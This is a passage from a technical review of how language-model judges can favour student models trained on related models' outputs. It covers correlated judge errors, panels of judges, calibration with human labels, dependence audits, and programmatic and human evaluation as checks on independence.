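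Within these limits, a judge-specific bonus probably explains a minority of what DPO added to Zephyr's AlpacaEval score, and it is unlikely to explain the high score Zephyr had already reached after SFT. Readers cannot tell from the published scores how much of the rest reflects preferences that language models share but users do not. Tunstall and colleagues released their code and data, and each training run took only two to four hours on 16 GPUs, so other researchers could recreate both stages and ask people to compare the answers.

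## What makes an evaluation independent of the training data

An evaluation is independent of a student's training data if the judge's errors have nothing to do with which model wrote or labeled that data. Suppose a judge's average score for a student trained on data from source m is

$$S_m = q_m + e_m$$

where q_m is the true average quality of the student's answers and e_m is the judge's average error. The judge is independent of the data if e_m is the same for every source. The errors then cancel when a developer compares two students, or one student before and after training.

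A judge that gives every answer a point too many is a poor judge but can still be independent, whereas an otherwise excellent judge is not independent if it adds half a point only for students that learned from its own text.

Research on search engines gives an example of a judge that is useful but not independent. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) took systems entered in a 2024 retrieval competition and reordered each system's results with Umbrela, a tool that uses a language model to rate how relevant a document is. According to human assessors, the reordering improved the results. But when Umbrela also did the grading, twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1, while the assessors' labels gave them 0.68 to 0.72. For pairs of reordered systems, Umbrela and the assessors disagreed about which was better 18% of the time, more than twice as often as for the original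 systems.

So the improvement was real, but the score was still badly inflated. A student trained on GPT-4's labels could also improve and get an inflated score, though to a lesser degree, because it only learns to imitate the judge's ratings, while the search systems used them directly.

### Why judges from different companies share errors

Even a judge from another company may make the same mistakes as the model family that produced the training data, because companies train their models on overlapping text and often on the output of one another's models.

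In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority label from 100 people counted as correct. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their mistakes had been independent. All nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and about 29 of those answers were wrong.

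The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. Judges from the same company had only slightly more similar errors (0.44) than judges from different companies (0.39). The three pairs with the most similar errors all paired judges from different companies: Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Mistral Large 3 with DeepSeek-V3.

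Newer models show the same pattern when they choose the better of two answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time on 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open models was only 0.07.

Some of the 0.56 may come from mistakes in the reference labels. The pairs came from RewardBench 2, a benchmark that Kohli avoided because language models had supplied some of its labels. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and two judges independently make mistakes on 4% of the pairs. Both will appear 92% accurate, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of about 0.46, because both judges disagree with nearly all of the wrong labels. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and found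 little change, but they report this for a group of open models that were right only 63% of the time, and a few wrong labels matter much less at that accuracy.

Shared errors make an evaluation circular when they concern something a student can learn, such as formatting. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. The figures below are the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose.

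| Judge | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 |

On 30 of these pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. If a student model had learned heavy formatting from GPT-4o, replacing GPT-4o with Gemini or Claude as the judge could therefore inflate its scores even more.

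### What a second judge can prove

Suppose model A wrote a student model's training data, and both A and an unrelated model B judge the student before and after training. The table gives the gain in win rate, in percentage points, for four invented cases.

| What happened | Gain according to A | Gain according to B | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student improved, and both judges noticed | 10 | 10 | 10 |
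| The student improved a little and learned a style that both judges overrate | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| The student improved a little and learned a style that only A overrates | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| The student improved, but B guesses in 60% of comparisons | 10 | 4 | 10 |

A developer sees only the two middle columns, where the first two rows look the same and so do the last two. Agreement therefore rules out only a preference unique to A, and disagreement doesn't show whether A is biased or B is a poor judge.

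Li and colleagues therefore formally define preference leakage by comparing the related judge with an unrelated one that is equally good at assessing quality. In practice, developers need outside evidence of B's skill, such as its accuracy on pairs with known answers.

Dietz and colleagues suggest keeping one model family for evaluation only, so that no system under test uses it. They concede that some bias may remain because the families' training text overlaps. The rule is still worth following because it removes the most direct way a judge's preferences can influence a student model, and it takes little effort if the developers choose the judge before they collect the data.

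### Panels of judges

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges, which reduces the effect of a preference that only one judge has but not of one they all share. If one judge in a panel of five gives a student an undeserved bonus of 5 points and the others give none, the average bonus is 1 point. If all five give the bonus, the average is 5 points.

Pombal and colleagues tried a committee of five large models, one each from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, GPT and Claude families. On instructions that a program can check, the committee's majority vote was at least as accurate as its members, and it reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. The improvement came more from the quality of the judges than from the variety of families.

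They also used the committee as the standard of quality for medical conversations, and point out that this understates self-preference because each family votes on the standard. The same would happen if the model that wrote a student model's training data sat on the panel. Dietz and colleagues recommend excluding the vote of any judge that shares lineage with the system it is grading.

The choice of judges on a panel can greatly affect its verdicts. Awuni and colleagues compared a panel that gave four model families equal weight with panels of different make-up, and found that 18.5% of pairwise outcomes changed. That figure probably reflects ordinary disagreement between judges as well as family preference. Even the full panel was not very reliable. On pairs where two human annotators agreed, it matched their verdict 57% of the time, compared with 42% for always giving the most common verdict.

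Correlated errors also limit how much evidence a large panel provides. A standard formula from survey statistics converts n judges with an average error correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

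| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven companies | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, judging product data | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six leading models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues, the six plus five open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

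The studies disagree about whether such panels are worth using. Kohli found that the best single judge did about as well as the panel of nine on one dataset and clearly better on the others, and that elaborate voting methods barely helped. In *SynthAVE* (2026), the panel of 21 beat each of its members. Even where Kohli's result holds, a panel can be a sensible precaution because nobody knows in advance which single judge will be best.

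Hossain and colleagues got the most independent evidence by mixing strong and weak judges, but the mixed panel was not always the most accurate. On the 400 pairs, the mixed panel of 11 judges was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT, Claude and Grok alone were right 93.3% of the time. On a set of safety comparisons, the mixed panel was right more often, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

Counting every vote as separate evidence can also make a small difference look conclusive. Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 answer pairs from one category of the benchmark, with ten judges voting on each pair. The result was statistically significant in 79% of the samples when they treated the 1,000 votes as independent, but in 52% when they treated each pair as one observation. There was almost no such error in maths, so its size depends on the task.

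These figures describe how judges relate to one another and don't directly measure independence from the training data. The judges on a panel could make nearly unrelated errors on most questions and still all overrate the one habit that a student model has learned.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

If people have labeled some of the comparisons, a developer can measure a judge's bias and subtract it. Li and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 as the target model, on pairs from three datasets of human preferences. They measured what they call error bias:

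$$\text{Error bias} = \frac{N(\text{judge: target},\ \text{people: other})}{N(\text{people: other})} - \frac{N(\text{judge: other},\ \text{people: target})}{N(\text{people: target})}$$

Each N is a number of pairs. Suppose people preferred the target's answer in 100 pairs and the other answer in another 100. If the judge disagreed with them on 22 pairs in the first group and 40 in the second, the error bias is 18 percentage points.

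| Method | What it changes | Error bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 17.8 |
| Warning | The prompt tells the judge not to favour its own text | 18.3 |
| Written reasoning | The judge explains its thinking before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrase | A rewrite makes the text less familiar to the judge | 18.7 |
| Auto-calibration | One correction, estimated from held-out examples, applies to all verdicts | 20.7 |
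| Contextual calibration | Each correction comes from held-out examples similar to the case | 7.3 |

Contextual calibration removed more than half of the bias, far more than any other method. The single correction would fail if the bias varies between kinds of question. For example, if a judge favours the target by 12 points on writing and 2 points on maths, its average bias is 7 points. Subtracting 7 everywhere leaves a 5-point bias towards the target in writing and creates a 5-point bias against it in maths.

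The failure of paraphrasing is more surprising, because rewriting students' answers had reduced the same group's leakage scores. But those scores measure the gap between two judges, which a rewrite can narrow even if both judges still disagree with people.

The meaning of the 17.8 points is also unclear. According to the main text, one answer in each pair came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. According to the appendix, GPT-4 itself wrote the other answer. If the appendix is right, the test measured whether the judge favours GPT-4 over its students, so the successful correction reduced self-preference and may have no effect on leakage.

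Calibration also requires held-out examples that resemble the new student's answers, so a developer with an unusual student needs fresh human labels. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that, when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the required amount of human-labeled data by more than half.

### Changing how the judge works

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce bias by changing the judge's task. They had judges choose between two answers five times, once each for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer chosen most often won. The idea is that a familiar style can sway one overall impression more easily than five specific decisions.

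This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in four models with strong self-preference. The bias fell by 69.9% in LongCat-Flash-Chat, so it fell by only 10% to 19% on average in the other three, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall average. Asking for written reasoning sometimes increased the bias. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had judged which answers counted as equally good, so the standard includes any preferences they share.

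The same study shows why a developer can't test a judge once and trust its successors. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 showed almost no self-preference (0.024), but V3.2 showed a lot (0.226).

Soumik had the judge reason step by step and score five criteria, then repeat this with the answers in the opposite order, and counted a change of verdict as a tie. Together, these steps raised agreement with human votes on 400 MT-Bench comparisons by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, to about 70% for both. The gain for GPT-4o was too small to be statistically clear.

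A judge could agree with people more often overall and still favour one student as much as before, so better agreement doesn't establish independence. To test independence, researchers would have to apply these methods to students of different writers and see whether the gap between related and unrelated judges shrinks.

### Auditing how closely two models are related

Researchers can also measure the dependence between models directly, as Goel and colleagues did. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, looked for questions that two models get wrong together more often than the difficulty of the questions would predict. Their main index for models i and j is

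$$\text{BEI}(i,j) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t^{\,w}\,\big(Y_{i,t}\,Y_{j,t} - p_{i,t}\,p_{j,t}\big)$$

For each of T questions, Y is 1 if a model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and p is the probability that the model fails a question of that difficulty. The weight a_t is the share of the other models that answered correctly, and w sets how strongly easy questions count. If two models each fail 5% of the questions at some level of difficulty and their errors are independent, they should both fail the same question 0.25% of the time. Joint failures well above that rate suggest that the models share a blind spot. A second index measures whether the models also pick the same wrong option.

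Kuai and colleagues used biology and psychology questions to calculate both indices for 18 models. They then had three of the models judge answers to law and business questions. When a judge was more closely related to a model, more of the answers it approved from that model tended to be wrong, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.52 for the two indices. On maths problems, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.46.

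This audit would be very useful because it needs only the models' answers, not information about their training. But the measure of judge bias can make a weaker model look overrated even when the judge treats both models alike. Suppose a judge approves 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. If a model is right 80% of the time, 92% of its approved answers are correct. If it is right only half the time, the figure is 75%. Weaker models also have more errors to share, which can raise the index, so differences in ability could explain part of the correlation. An ordinary correlation between the models' errors, which takes their error rates into account, was almost unrelated to the measure of judge bias (0.06).

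Using the audit to improve a panel of judges added little. Giving less weight to closely related judges raised accuracy from 84.7% to 88.2%, but weighting judges by accuracy alone raised it to 88.1%.

### Answers that a program can check, and human votes

A program that runs unit tests or looks for forbidden commas doesn't judge style, so its errors can't depend on who wrote the training data. This holds only when a program does the checking, because Pombal and colleagues found self-preference in language models that judged the same criteria.

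Programmatic checks cover only part of what a chat model does, and don't measure whether advice is clear or a story is good. They also don't prevent test questions from leaking into the training data. Pombal and colleagues reduced that risk by using only programming problems published after 4 January 2025, but a cutoff date helps only if the training data was collected before it.

Human votes are the most direct test of whether people find a student more useful. People share some errors too, but fewer than models do. Kohli estimated that ten people's labels are worth about 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. Dietz and colleagues warn that people who see a model's label first may just approve it, so annotators should vote without seeing one.

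Cost is less of an obstacle to human evaluation in a final test than in daily development. At AlpacaEval's price of $300 per 1,000 human comparisons, comparing a student model's answers before and after DPO on 1,600 prompts would cost about $480. The win rate would have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a moderate gain. A model judge can still evaluate the dozens of intermediate versions.

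### Who does what in newer recipes

A full account of a recipe would name the base model, the source of the prompts and the opponent in any pairwise benchmark, as well as the writer, labeler and judge. It should also trace the training data back more than one step, because a judge's habits can reach a student through an intermediate model.

Three recipes from 2025 and 2026, all covered in earlier sections, avoid some of Zephyr's overlaps and keep others.

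| Recipe | Writer | Labeler | Judge | Remaining link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, version without a labeler | A larger and a smaller model, for the preference pairs | None: the larger model's answer is always the chosen one | A version of GPT-4, on AlpacaEval | The larger model's style, if GPT-4 overrates it |
| DeShong and colleagues, dental coaching | Claude Sonnet 5 | None | Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and three others | Claude as both writer and judge, with other judges for comparison |
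| Nahhas and colleagues, ranking children's stories | Not applicable: the student ranks stories | A model from one family | A model from another family | Errors that the two families share |

The first recipe removes the overlap between labeler and judge. The second keeps an overlap between writer and judge but lets readers compare the results with those from other judges. The third works only to the extent that the two model families make different mistakes.

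Switching away from OpenAI's models does not by itself make an evaluation independent. A developer might train a Qwen base model on answers from a larger Qwen model and use a third Qwen model as the judge. The writer and judge would come from the same family, as they did in 2023, but now the student would too. The student and judge would still be related even if people had written all the training answers, and Goel and colleagues found that judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.
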